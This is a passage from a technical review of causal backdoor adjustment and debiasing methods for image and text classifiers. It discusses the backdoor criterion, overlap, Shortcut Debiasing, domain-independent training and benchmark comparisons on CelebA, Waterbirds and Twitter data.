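| Exact backdoor sum | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Averaged log-odds | 0.75 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the balanced answer for the CelebA photograph is "blond", and both forms of backdoor adjustment give "not blond".

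### Whether the bias variable is known and complete

The backdoor criterion requires the adjustment set to block every backdoor path, and adjusting for gender may leave some open. A network that adjusts for gender can still use hair length as a shortcut within each gender. Every term P(y|x,b) in the sum then depends on hair length, so averaging over b does not remove this second shortcut.

Finding all the relevant variables is hard. Puli, Zhang and colleagues note that datasets rarely record the hospital procedures that leave traces in X-ray images. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning*, conclude that backdoor adjustment suits confounders identified and observed in advance, and that visual biases are often too complex to identify and observe this way. They recommend front-door adjustment for the other cases. It doesn't require observing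 the confounder, but it has other requirements, including a measured variable that carries the effect of the image on the label.

The adjustment requires outside information, because image-label pairs alone cannot identify the effect. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) similarly argues that robust classifiers in general need additional knowledge, such as bias labels. Those labels must also be accurate.

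Sometimes the image can supply the missing variable. Jerzak, Johansson and Daoud (2023), in *Integrating Earth Observation Data into Causal Inference*, study anti-poverty programmes in African villages. Officials may have chosen the villages by unrecorded signs of poverty that are partly visible from space. If satellite images fully determine this confounder, adjusting for the images is enough. However, the treatment in that study is the aid programme, and the image is used only for adjustment, whereas in a classifier the image X is already the treatment. A b computed from X is downstream of X, and if b can be computed from X, then X and b do not overlap.

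### Variables downstream of the image

The first condition of the backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for any descendant of the image. This excludes a network's guess at a person's gender from the photograph, even if the guess is right for 99% of the pictures. The person's actual gender is not a descendant of the image, because it exists before anyone takes the photograph.

Adjusting for a descendant does the most damage when the descendant is a mediator, a variable through which the image affects the label, like blood pressure in the drug example. Removing the effect through the mediator may be the goal when the mediator is a shortcut, but the target is then a direct effect, whereas P(y|do(x)) is the total effect along all routes from image to label. Liu and colleagues describe methods that explicitly target the direct effect. These methods change the image while keeping the mediator's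 distribution as it was before the change, which requires stronger assumptions than an ordinary intervention.

*CouCE* (2026) shows how blocking a backdoor path can be confused with removing a shortcut's influence. It trains networks to place similar images close together, and its graph includes a background B and spurious features Z that the network extracts from the image X. B affects X and Z, X affects Z, and both X and Z affect the final comparison of images. *CouCE* averages over B, which satisfies the backdoor criterion because B is not a descendant of X and averaging over it blocks the path X ← B → Z. But X → Z stays open, because an image with grass in it still yields grass features after an intervention. P(·|do(X)) includes the influence of those features, so even a perfect estimate of it would still depend on the background.

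A mediator can also carry information that the task needs. A small yellow blur is more likely to be a tennis ball if it lies on a tennis court, and averaging over the background would discard this clue. Liu and colleagues mention work that recommends keeping such context. Veitch and colleagues give an example from product reviews, where enthusiastic customers write longer and more detailed reviews, which other customers then find more helpful. They think each analyst should decide whether a classifier of helpfulness should ignore enthusiasm. The causal graph can show the path from enthusiasm to helpfulness, but not whether the path is legitimate.

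Selection causes a related problem. Suppose cows and penguins were equally common on grass and on snow, but a collector kept every picture of a cow on grass or a penguin on snow, and only one in nine of the others. Cows would then make up 90% of the animals on grass and 10% of those on snow, as in the calculation above, without any common cause. Label and background both affect whether a picture enters the collection, so using only the collected pictures means conditioning on a collider. The backdoor formula cannot correct this, because the P(y|x,b) it averages already reflects the collector's choices.

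Leaving out some classes can be enough to cause such a distortion. *Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality* (2023) studies data that lack some labels but keep the relative frequencies of the rest. If the label depends on both the treatment and a covariate, the omission makes the treatment and covariate correlated, even where correctly reweighting the full data would have made them independent. Every image dataset with a fixed list of classes omits some labels in this way.

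### Overlap between images and bias values

The term P(y|x,b) is defined only if x and b can occur together. The backdoor sum uses this term for every value of b, so every image x must be able to occur with every value of b, a requirement known as overlap or positivity. A photograph that plainly shows a man never comes with the gender label "female". When the adjusted classifier runs on this photograph with the extra input set to "female", it extrapolates to a case that cannot exist in the training data.

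*Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2021) analyses this situation, in which the confounder is a function h(x) of the treatment. All confounders are then known, but overlap fails, and causal inference is impossible without further assumptions. In the paper's example, the outcome is b + h(x). Since b always equals h(x), any rule αb + βh(x) with α + β = 2 fits the data perfectly, including 2b and 2h(x). These rules give different predictions once someone changes b without changing x. In the same way, the data did not determine how a network should split its reliance on gender between the image and the extra input. The designer chose the weight penalty that settled the split, and no amount of data can confirm that the choice was right.

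In the hair example, let x now be the whole photograph, and let half of the light-haired men be blond. For a light-haired man, the data fix the prediction at 0.5 when the extra input is "male". When it is "female", any value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well, so with equal weights his adjusted prediction can lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. For a light-haired woman, the range is 0.45 to 0.95. The intended answer of 0.70 lies in both ranges, but the data give no reason to choose it over the other values.

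Overlap gets worse as images get sharper. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) proves that overlap fails whenever one can reconstruct the confounder from a growing number of causes, since each value of the confounder then has its own separate region of the data. The causes of an image's label are its pixels, and sharper images reveal gender and background more reliably. More images need not help either. In simulations with poor overlap, *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition* (2024) found that ordinary regression adjustment became less stable as the sample grew. Its remedy is to assume that treatment and confounder make separate, additive contributions to the outcome, which works there because the treatment still varies a little for any given value of the confounder. In the example with b + h(x), the contributions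 are also additive, but additivity alone doesn't help because b and h(x) never differ.

Puli, Perotte and Ranganath offer two defences. The first is to intervene on a feature g(x) and let the rest of the image vary. Overlap then only has to hold between g(x) and b. Hair colour and gender meet this requirement in CelebA, since the training set includes blond men. The second keeps the whole image but assumes that its signs of gender have no effect on the label once b is fixed, which is at least plausible for hair colour. One may then replace a photograph of a man with one of a woman with the same hair, for whom the setting "female" does occur in the data. A large extra input is supposed to teach the network to treat the two photographs alike.

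*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) uses a similar strategy for text. Adjusting for the entire text would violate overlap, because the text determines the attribute under study, such as tone. The method therefore learns a summary of the text that keeps the information needed to adjust for confounding and drops enough of the rest to restore overlap.

Makar and colleagues require only that every pair of label and bias value occurs in training, which anyone can check by counting. CelebA meets this requirement, but a collection with no tortoises by the sea does not. This weaker requirement is enough for their method because it weights label-bias pairs and never needs P(y|x,b) for a whole image. The backdoor sum does need that probability, so the weaker requirement is not enough to make it valid.

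### Separating the target feature from the bias

Most of these defences replace the image with a target feature x_T, so they assume that such a feature exists and that a network can extract it. Makar and colleagues explicitly assume a graph in which the label affects the image only through x_T, and some unknown function recovers x_T completely from the pixels.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues show that when the pixels mix the label y with the bias b, balancing the data so that y and b are independent does not make every feature safe to use. In a simplified version of their example, an image has two measurements, y − b and y + b, each with some noise. The first measurement rises with y in the balanced data, but if b later tends to be twice as large as y, it falls as y rises. A classifier that learned to rely on it can then do worse than one that ignores the image. The sum of the two measurements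 is 2y plus noise, since b cancels out. It is safe to use because b does not help predict y once we know the sum.

The brightness of hair in a photograph depends on both the hair's colour and the lighting. If studio portraits show more blond people than snapshots do, the lighting becomes a shortcut. No set of pixels contains the hair colour alone, so the network has to estimate the lighting from the rest of the picture and correct for it. A method that stops the network from representing the lighting could therefore make it classify hair colour less accurately.

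Separation is more practical for backgrounds. To judge people's emotions from pictures that also show their surroundings, *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (2024) masks the person in each training image, passes the rest through a pre-trained network and uses the resulting features to represent the context. Puli, Zhang and colleagues similarly use the parts of chest X-rays outside the lungs as the bias variable in detecting pneumonia.

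A mask separates the pixels of the person from those of the background, but it doesn't fully separate the information they carry. The masked background still shows the person's outline, including their posture, which is a sign of emotion. Light from the surroundings also falls on the face, so some information about the background remains in the person's pixels. For gender and hair, there is no obvious boundary for a mask to follow. Liu and colleagues list the entanglement of causal and non-causal features among the unsolved problems in combining causal inference with deep learning.

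### Stable probabilities and the choice of weights

The adjusted prediction is built from P(y|x_T,b), as estimated in training, so this probability must stay the same wherever people use the classifier. But if it does, and the image shows b, the ordinary prediction needs no correction. In the hair example, 0.9 for light-haired women and 0.5 for light-haired men remain correct however many light-haired men appear in new data. Schölkopf and colleagues argue more generally that when images cause labels, a change in the distribution of images gives no reason to expect a change in P(y|x). Averaging over gender then only discards information, so a designer would need some other reason to do it, such as a rule against using gender or too few light-haired men for the network to learn from.

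A shortcut fails when P(y|x_T,b) changes. This happened in the earlier table with swapped rates, but the adjusted estimate of 0.70 was still correct because the changes for men and women cancelled out. If the men's rate alone had risen, from 0.5 to 0.9, the right answer would have been 0.9 for both men and women, and 0.70 would have been too low.

Veitch and colleagues' guarantee that the best invariant predictor carries over to new data has an extra condition for the graph in which the image causes the label and an unobserved common cause links b to the label. The target feature and the common cause must contribute additively to the label, so that a change in the common cause shifts the label by the same amount whatever the target feature is. If the two interact, the relation between feature and label can differ between settings, and no method can learn the new relation from the old data.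 Hair and gender interact in this way in the hair example. Nobody with dark-looking hair is blond, so light-looking hair raises the probability of being blond by 0.9 for women and by 0.5 for men.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) sorts the changes between datasets by causal direction. The population or the annotators' policy may change when the image causes the label, while the frequency of the disease or how it appears in the body may change when the label causes the image. The repair depends on the type of change. If new annotators count strawberry blond as red, no choice of P(b) will help, and someone has to recalibrate the labels or redo some of them. If only the label frequencies change, Bayes' rule is enough to correct the predictions. For example, if cows are in 20% of the pictures instead of half, the balanced answer for the blurred animal drops from 0.75 to 0.43.

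The weights P(b) also assume how common each value of b will be where people use the classifier. The usual choices are equal weights and training frequencies, and either may be wrong. For a collection with 90% men in which hair and gender are independent, the adjusted estimate for light-looking hair is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, compared with 0.70 for equal weights. The balanced answer in the anticausal graph does not have this problem. Puli, Zhang and colleagues show that their results hold for any weights, as long as every value of b has a positive weight. For example, once cows and penguins are equally common on both backgrounds, the blurred picture has a 0.75 chance of showing a cow on either grass or snow, so every weighted average is 0.75.

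## Image experiments in which the bias variable is labelled

Some image datasets label the bias variable for every picture, as CelebA does with gender. Researchers can then compare a classifier's errors on men and women, whatever causal graph they assume. The most direct test of backdoor adjustment on such data comes from *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing*, whose method, Shortcut Debiasing, joins a block of zeros or ones to the image features. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and seven other methods on images of faces, pets and handwritten digits.

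### Equalised odds and fair accuracy

Zhang and colleagues measure bias by the equalised odds gap. For hair colour, this is the difference between how often the classifier predicts "blond" for women and for men, calculated separately for people who are blond and people who are not, then averaged. Their other measure, fair accuracy, is the accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. Blond men make up 25% of that test set, compared with less than 1% of CelebA's own.

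The two measures together show which groups the classifier gets wrong more often. A group is typical if guessing hair colour from gender gives the right answer (blond women and non-blond men) and atypical if it gives the wrong one (blond men and non-blond women). If the classifier answers "blond" more often for women than for men, both among blond people and among non-blond people, the equalised odds gap equals its average accuracy on the typical groups minus that on the atypical groups. Fair accuracy is halfway between those two averages. With ordinary training, the blond-hair classifier had a fair accuracy of 78.77% and a gap of 40.82 points, so its average accuracy was about 99% on the typical groups and 58% on the atypical ones.

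### The simple version of Shortcut Debiasing

The simple version, described earlier, uses an artificial vector of 100 zeros or 100 ones in training and 100 halves for every test image. Zhang and colleagues tried it on two CelebA labels, blond hair and attractiveness, with gender as the bias variable. On blond hair, the equalised odds gap fell from 40.82 to 10.09 points and fair accuracy rose from 78.77% to 91.53%. On attractiveness, the gap fell only from 26.24 to 24.06 points and fair accuracy rose only from 76.72% to 77.25%.

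To find out why, they ran each test image once with the male vector and once with the female vector, and measured how much the probability of the correct label changed. The average change was 0.26 for blond hair but only 0.01 for attractiveness. The network hardly used the artificial vector in the attractiveness task, and was presumably still reading gender from the face. The earlier calculation predicts this failure of absorption when the extra input is weak.

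### Training the network to use the artificial vector

The full version of Shortcut Debiasing makes the numbers in the artificial vectors trainable and alternates between two updates:

1. The label update adjusts the encoder, which turns a photograph into features, and the head, which turns features into scores, so that together they predict the label.
2. The enhancement update leaves the encoder alone. For each possible label, it takes the score with the person's own group vector and subtracts the score with a fixed random vector. It puts these differences through a softmax, then adjusts the vectors and the head to raise the value for the correct label.

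Zhang and colleagues justify the enhancement update with Bayes' rule:

P(y|x,b) = [P(x|y,b) / P(x|b)] × P(y|b)

The factor P(y|b) is how common the label is in each group, and it contains the association between attractiveness and gender. The enhancement update trains the artificial vector to supply this factor, so the classifier needs the image only for the rest. Giving everyone the same vector at test time then removes the difference between the groups.

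The argument works if the update maximises the logarithm of the softmax value, but the published formula maximises the value itself, which would push each vector towards always predicting its group's most common label. The encoder can also still use gender, because the label update rewards any feature that lowers the training error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network learns the bias only from the artificial vector, but Bayes' rule can't establish that.

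In practice, the enhancement update increased the network's use of the vector in all four CelebA tasks tested, and the equalised odds gap fell at the same time. Two tasks pair a label with gender, and two pair a label with age, recorded as young or not. The network was a pretrained ResNet-18, and each figure is an average of three runs.

| Equalised odds gap | Ordinary training | Adversarial debiasing | Domain-independent training | Shortcut Debiasing (full) |
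|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender | 40.82 | 33.44 | 7.76 | 4.97 |
| Attractive, gender | 26.24 | 11.56 | 23.01 | 5.18 |
| Big nose, age | 17.78 | 7.11 | 10.63 | 5.38 |
| Pale skin, age | 14.07 | 3.50 | 4.53 | 1.23 |
| Average gap | 24.72 | 13.90 | 11.48 | 4.19 |
| Average fair accuracy | 79.74% | 79.45% | 83.26% | 85.23% |

The contrastive method FSCL came closest to Shortcut Debiasing on the average gap, at 6.18 points. It trains the network to give similar features to people with the same label but different genders. On pale skin, its gap of 1.18 points was slightly smaller than Shortcut Debiasing's.

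The full version reached a fair accuracy of 80.54% on attractiveness. It still labelled women "attractive" more often, but accuracy rose from about 64% to 78% on the atypical groups and fell from about 90% to 83% on the typical groups. The method therefore gives up some of the shortcut's benefit to reduce its harm, much as in the invented hair example. On a test set with the same mix of groups as the training set, average accuracy hardly changed, going from 86.01% to 85.86%.

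Shortcut Debiasing also did best on three other datasets. From UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, Zhang and colleagues built a training set that linked gender, the label, to ethnicity. In Dogs and Cats the bias variable is the animal's colour, and in BiasedMNIST it is a colour added to handwritten digits. The table gives the equalised odds gap, with fair accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Domain-independent training | Shortcut Debiasing (full) |
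|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 15.70 (88.53%) | 1.62 (89.81%) | 0.96 (91.10%) |
| Dogs and Cats | 14.29 (91.64%) | 6.11 (92.75%) | 4.23 (94.87%) |
| BiasedMNIST | 28.21 (90.60%) | 11.33 (93.24%) | 7.02 (96.40%) |

The improvement also appeared with another type of network, the older VGG-16, where the gap on attractiveness fell from 24.18 to 5.76. When Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the association between gender and ethnicity in UTKFace, the accuracy advantage over ordinary training grew as the association became stronger. The length of the artificial vector made no clear difference in the full version, which is plausible because a short vector can compensate by taking on larger values during training.

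### Domain-independent training

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, proposed another way to combine predictions across groups. Their network has one shared encoder and a separate output layer for each group. Each training image updates the encoder and the output layer for the gender of the person shown. At test time, the network adds the scores from all the layers, so again it needs no gender labels. This gives the same answers as the NWGM with equal weights, and Wang and colleagues note the link to the geometric mean in a footnote.

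Their main test is a modified version of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. They turned some pictures grey, so that five of the classes were 95% colour and the other five were 95% grey. They tested on a full set of colour pictures and a full set of grey ones. A network trained in the ordinary way on the modified set got 89.0% of the colour pictures right. A network trained only on grey pictures got 93.0% of the colour pictures right, so the shortcut did more harm than having no colour pictures in training.

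Wang and colleagues also trained a network on CelebA to recognise facial attributes, and evaluated it on 34 of them. The measure there is mean average precision, which rewards ranking images that have an attribute above images that lack it. They weighted the men and women who have each attribute equally. The results show how much depends on the way the group predictions are combined:

| Prediction | Modified CIFAR-10, accuracy | CelebA, mean average precision |
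|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5 | 74.7 |
| Output layer of the image's own group | 88.9 | 73.8 |
| Sum of probabilities over the groups | not reported | 76.0 |
| Sum of scores over the groups | 92.0 | 76.3 |

The sum of probabilities is the backdoor formula with equal weights, apart from a constant factor, so the last two rows compare the exact formula with its usual approximation. The approximation did 0.3 points better, but the CelebA figures come from single runs, and that difference is too small to show that it is the better choice.

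Another of their experiments supports the earlier point that summing over b removes nothing by itself. They trained a network to predict the class and the colour type jointly, as one of 20 combinations. Summing its probabilities over colour and grey gave 87.3% accuracy, less than ordinary training gave. Dividing each probability by its combination's frequency in the training data before summing raised accuracy to 90.3%.

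Domain-independent training helped most where the bias was strong. It improved 24 of the 34 CelebA attributes, including every attribute for which at least 80% of the positive training examples came from one gender. When an attribute was less strongly associated with gender, the harm from training each output layer on fewer images could outweigh the benefit.

Zhang and colleagues' results are uneven in the same way. Domain-independent training left a gap of 7.76 points on blond hair but 23.01 on attractiveness, close to the 10.09 and 24.06 of the simple version of Shortcut Debiasing. The two methods may fail for the same reason. Gender is constant among women, so the women's output layer cannot use it to distinguish between them. But the layer still has to learn how common the label "attractive" is among women, and it can store part of that rate in its weights on features that nearly all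 women share. Those weights still raise women's scores after the network adds the layers together.

### How much the averaging contributes

In Shortcut Debiasing, the averaging removes only the influence of a feature that the experimenters planted, so the result depends on how much of the classifier's reliance on gender the training has moved to that feature. The attractiveness task is good evidence of this dependence, because both versions of the method use a mean vector at test time. The simple version left a gap of 24.06 points and the full version left 5.18, so the difference of about 19 points comes from the training. With a linear head, the choice of vector at test time could only move the threshold. Rerunning the full version with the same vector for everyone, such as the male one, would be a simple test of how much the averaging matters.

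In *BAdd*, a later method, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) omit the averaging. They train with features that encode the bias variable added to the image features, then drop the added features and refit the last layer on the image features alone. They argue that the added features keep the error on typical images close to zero, so most of the learning comes from atypical ones. This is a harder test than averaging, because refitting on skewed data would bring the shortcut back if the image features still contained it.

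The results suggest that training with *BAdd* changed the features. In one experiment, Sarridis and colleagues trained on handwritten digits in which 99.9% of the examples of each digit had the same background colour. Accuracy on digits with evenly mixed colours was 11.8% with ordinary training and 91.7% with *BAdd*. They also put each test digit on ten different background colours and compared its features across them. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.42 with ordinary training and 0.97 with *BAdd*.

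Zhang and colleagues' own evidence about the features is weaker. In a two-dimensional plot of the features from the attractiveness task, men and women form partly separate clusters after ordinary training and overlap after Shortcut Debiasing. A classifier might still extract information that such a plot does not show, so training a new classifier to predict gender from the features would be more convincing.

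In domain-independent training, by contrast, the averaging matters a great deal. On the modified CIFAR-10, the same network scored 88.9% when it used only the output layer for the image's own group and 92.0% when the outputs of all the groups' layers were summed. Separate layers can give different weights to the same image feature, so combining them can change the ranking of the images as well as the threshold. Neither method's results show that it estimated a causal effect correctly, since a method can improve accuracy on a balanced test set even if the causal graph is wrong.

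### Why ignoring gender can leave an equalised odds gap

A prediction based only on the target feature x_T is the same for a man and a woman with the same hair. Equalised odds instead compares men and women with the same label, whose hair may differ, so the two requirements can conflict.

In the earlier example of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 450 women and 50 men had light-looking hair. Of these, 405 women and 25 men were blond, and no one else was. Suppose a classifier predicts "blond" for everyone with light-looking hair, without using gender.

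1. It finds every blond woman and every blond man, so there is no difference among blond people.
2. It wrongly answers "blond" for 45 of the 595 women who are not blond, or 7.6%.
3. It makes the same mistake for 25 of the 975 men who are not blond, or 2.6%.
4. The equalised odds gap is the average of 0 and 5.0, or 2.5 points.

A classifier could close this gap by also labelling a random 5% of the dark-haired men "blond". It would then use gender and make more mistakes, but its equalised odds score would improve. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a classifier relies on the target feature alone. A classifier that does rely on it alone can still have a larger gap, so some of the 4 or 5 points that remain after Shortcut Debiasing may not come from a shortcut.

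Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* that an ideal classifier satisfies equalised odds under three assumptions: a signal in the image fully determines the label, the classifier can recover this signal perfectly, and the bias variable is associated with the signal only because of how the training data were collected. The published proof covers the case where the relations are linear and the label is a single number. Under these assumptions the ideal classifier makes no mistakes, so its error rates are the same in every group. Real classifiers make mistakes, and these can be more common in one group because its images are harder to classify.

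Reimers and colleagues also describe a system that predicts absence from work, which does not fit their assumptions. Sex influences absence wherever people use the system, for instance through pregnancy, so the association is not an artefact of the training data. Attractiveness may be similar. If annotators judged men and women by different standards, it is unclear what target feature a fair classifier should use.

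### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing is meant to remove information about the bias variable, here gender, directly from the image features. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the features, while the main network learns to predict the label and to make the adversary fail.

Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training did more harm than good. Accuracy on the modified CIFAR-10 was about 84% with two versions of the method, compared with 88.5% for ordinary training. On CelebA, mean average precision fell from 74.7 to 71.9. The method also did not fully remove the bias variable. A new classifier could tell colour from grey pictures with 99.0% accuracy using features from ordinary training, and with 78.2% accuracy using features from adversarial training.

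Useful features often reveal the bias variable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bank that must ignore an applicant's gender. The applicant's work as a nurse suggests that she is a woman, but the bank needs her employment history to judge the loan. They also tested a network trained only on colour pictures, so its training did not require it to distinguish colour from grey. A simple classifier could still use the network's features to separate the two with 82% accuracy. Removing this difference from the features would probably also remove information about the objects.

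Reimers and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the goal of making the features independent of the bias variable. Even a perfect classifier of blond hair would not meet this goal in CelebA. They propose making the features independent of the bias variable only among images with the same label, which is the condition behind equalised odds.

One experiment compared an unconditional and a conditional penalty, both using the same measure of dependence, on pictures of cats and dogs with light or dark fur. When 90% of the dogs had dark fur and 90% of the cats had light fur, accuracy on a balanced test set was 77.3% with ordinary training, 75.7% with the unconditional penalty and 79.1% with the conditional one. The conditional penalty did better than the unconditional one in all eight settings where the training set was biased but contained every combination of animal and fur colour.

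In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial debiasing narrowed the average CelebA gap from 24.72 to 13.90 without improving fair accuracy. On UTKFace it made both measures worse, and the gap rose from 15.70 to 27.94. These results support their argument that learning the label and hiding the bias variable work against each other, although a poorly tuned adversary would produce similar results.

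### Other methods that use the same labels

Zhang and colleagues' comparison leaves out three obvious rivals that also use bias labels in training:

- Group-robust training, also called group DRO, is Sagawa and colleagues' method of minimising the worst group's error.
- Balanced sampling shows the network rare combinations of label and bias value more often.
- Last-layer retraining, also called DFR, keeps the features from ordinary training and refits only the last layer on data that are balanced across the groups.

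Published scores allow a rough comparison on blond hair. Sagawa and colleagues' group-robust training had a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, so its fair accuracy is at least 88.9% and its equalised odds gap is at most 11.1 points. Shortcut Debiasing had a fair accuracy of 92.02% and a gap of 4.97 points, which puts its worst-group accuracy between about 79% and 89.5%. It can therefore be at most slightly better than group-robust training on the worst group, and it may be much worse. Sagawa and colleagues also used a larger network, ResNet-50.

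In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, balanced sampling beat domain-independent training on CelebA, with a mean average precision of 77.6 compared with 76.3, but did worse on the modified CIFAR-10, at 89.1% compared with 92.0%. When one of the two groups consisted of pictures from a different collection, balanced sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training because the network overfitted the rare pictures, which were sampled repeatedly. Balanced sampling seems to work best when the groups look similar and the dataset is large.

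Chaibub Neto (*Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, 2020) argues that changing only the training data may not be enough, because the test images are still influenced by the confounder. His method estimates how much each learned feature changes with the bias variable among images with the same label, and subtracts that amount from the features of both training and test images. On coloured digits, this gave more stable predictions than balancing when the association between colour and label changed. However, unlike Shortcut Debiasing and domain-independent training, the method needs the bias label of every test image.

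Recent papers report very different scores for the established methods. The table shows worst-group accuracy for classifying blond hair in CelebA and for Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match their habitat. The figures come from *SAGE* (2026), *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* and *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025), which compares twelve methods.

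| Source | Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAGE* | Group-robust training | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| *SAGE* | Last-layer retraining | 88.3% | 92.9% |
| *Optimal Transport Reweighting* | Group-robust training | 89.3% | 90.6% |
| *Calibration Beats Robust Training* | Group-robust training, last layer only | 75.7% | 65.4% |
| *VB-Mitigator* | Group-robust training | 48.9% | 66.4% |
| *VB-Mitigator* | Domain-independent training | 84.9% | 91.6% |
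| *VB-Mitigator* | *BAdd* | 89.0% | 94.0% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the experiments. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* refits only the last layer, on features from a deliberately simple training setup. *VB-Mitigator* uses a subset of CelebA with a chosen level of gender bias, and takes each method's special settings from its original paper. Sagawa and colleagues had to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, which the weak weight penalty in *VB-Mitigator* may not have done. The four researchers behind *VB-Mitigator* also developed *BAdd*, so *BAdd*'s lead there needs independent confirmation.

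Results are also mixed on whether group-robust training or last-layer retraining works better. *SAGE* reports slightly better results for group-robust training on CelebA and better results for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Waterbirds is the only one of four standard benchmarks whose held-out data have a different mix of groups from the training data, which may favour last-layer retraining because it refits on held-out images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that group-robust training usually did better, probably because it can change the whole network. Two other correction methods in that study generally brought larger gains than either.

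*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is the most careful of these comparisons. It tuned every method, including ordinary training, on each of seven datasets and averaged five runs. Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. The table shows accuracy and the equalised odds gap for wavy hair in CelebA, with gender as the bias variable, and for Waterbirds. The gap penalty method adds the difference between groups to the training error.

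| Method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap | Waterbirds accuracy | Waterbirds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6% | 18.1 | 85.6% | 33.5 |
| Balanced sampling | 86.4% | 18.2 | 87.4% | 9.1 |
| Group-robust training | 86.1% | 21.3 | 85.5% | 32.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 86.6% | 18.2 | 89.8% | 2.2 |
| Gap penalty | 85.6% | 6.1 | 86.5% | 12.5 |

Last-layer retraining nearly eliminated the gap on Waterbirds but did not reduce it for wavy hair. Tan and colleagues suspect that links between objects and backgrounds are easier to correct than differences between social groups, and they warn against judging fairness methods on Waterbirds. They selected each model by its accuracy for men and for women, not by its equalised odds gap, so a method that could have narrowed the gap with other settings may look ineffective.

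Tan and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the size of Shortcut Debiasing's advantage. They found that the choice of optimiser and learning rate can change both accuracy and fairness, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the same optimiser and learning rate for all the methods they compared. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training classified blond hair with 91.6% accuracy on test data with the usual mix of groups, compared with 94.8% for Sagawa and colleagues' larger network. Better tuning might narrow the difference between the methods, though it is unlikely to account for a fall in the average gap from 24.72 to 4.19. Neither *VB-Mitigator* nor Tan and colleagues tested Shortcut Debiasing. Tan and colleagues left out causal methods because most of them assume a causal graph that is rarely available for such datasets.

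## Text experiments in which the confounder's influence is shifted

Most of the image experiments tested each classifier on one fixed mix of labels and bias values. Text researchers have instead varied the association between label and confounder in steps, from its strength in training to the reverse, and measured the classifier at each step. This shows how much backdoor adjustment helps when the association changes and how much it hurts performance when the association stays the same.

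### Changing only the link between label and confounder

Landeiro and Culotta introduced this design in 2016, in the paper that brought the backdoor formula to text classification. One of their datasets has 6,000 Twitter users, with equal numbers of men and women from New York and Los Angeles. The task is to predict the city from the tweets, and the confounder b is gender. They draw a training set and a test set as follows:

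1. Choose the share of men who live in New York, for example 30% in training and 90% in testing.
2. Set the share of women so that half of all users still live in New York (here 70% and 10%).
3. Draw users at random from the four groups to match these shares, with as many men as women, and leave out the rest.

Landeiro and Culotta kept P(y) and P(b) at one half in both the training and test sets, where y is city and b is gender, and changed only P(y|b). Otherwise a drop in accuracy might just mean that the test set had more New Yorkers. They varied the share of men in each city from 10% to 90%, so the correlation between city and gender ran from −0.8 to 0.8 and could differ by up to 1.6 between training and testing.

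The classifiers were logistic regressions, which add up a weight for each word a user has written. When the two correlations differed by 0.6 or more, the adjusted classifier with the extra input scaled to v = 10 was about 20 points more accurate than the ordinary one. It was also about 15 points more accurate than the adjusted classifier with v = 1, so most of the gain depended on making the extra input large enough to absorb the reliance on gender. With no shift, the adjustment with v = 10 lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

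Under large shifts on Twitter, training on a balanced subsample worked as well as the adjusted classifier with v = 10. On film reviews, it did about ten points worse than the other methods. There, the label was whether the review was positive, and b was whether the film was a horror film. Only 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so balancing discarded most of the data. Across both datasets, the adjusted classifier with v = 10 did better than the ordinary one at 19 of 32 levels of shift and worse at 8.

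The adjustment also changed which city individual words were evidence for. A word can be associated with New York among all users but with Los Angeles among men and women separately, the same kind of reversal as in the drug example. As the training bias grew, these reversals became much more common with the other methods but stayed about as common as before with v = 10.

### Shifts that happen on their own

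Landeiro and Culotta also tried to classify members of the Canadian Parliament as Liberal or Conservative from their speeches. The confounder b is whether a member's party is in government. In the 36th Parliament every Liberal was in government, and in the 39th every Conservative was. A classifier trained only on speeches from the 36th can't separate the language of Liberals from the language of governments. This is an extreme failure of overlap, which no adjustment can repair without new data. With five members of the 39th Parliament added to the training set, balanced subsampling led the other methods by 5 to 15 points. The adjusted classifier overtook it after 58 additions and finished about one point ahead.

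In 2018, Landeiro and Culotta looked for gradual shifts in tweets by members of the US Congress. The label was the member's party, and the confounder b was whether the tweet was about healthcare. They trained on tweets from late 2013 and tested on tweets from 2014 to 2016. The correlation between party and topic moved by at most about 0.4, far less than in the arranged tests. Even so, the ordinary classifier's F1 fell from 0.785 with no shift to 0.64 at the largest shift, where the adjusted classifier scored about 0.08 higher. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

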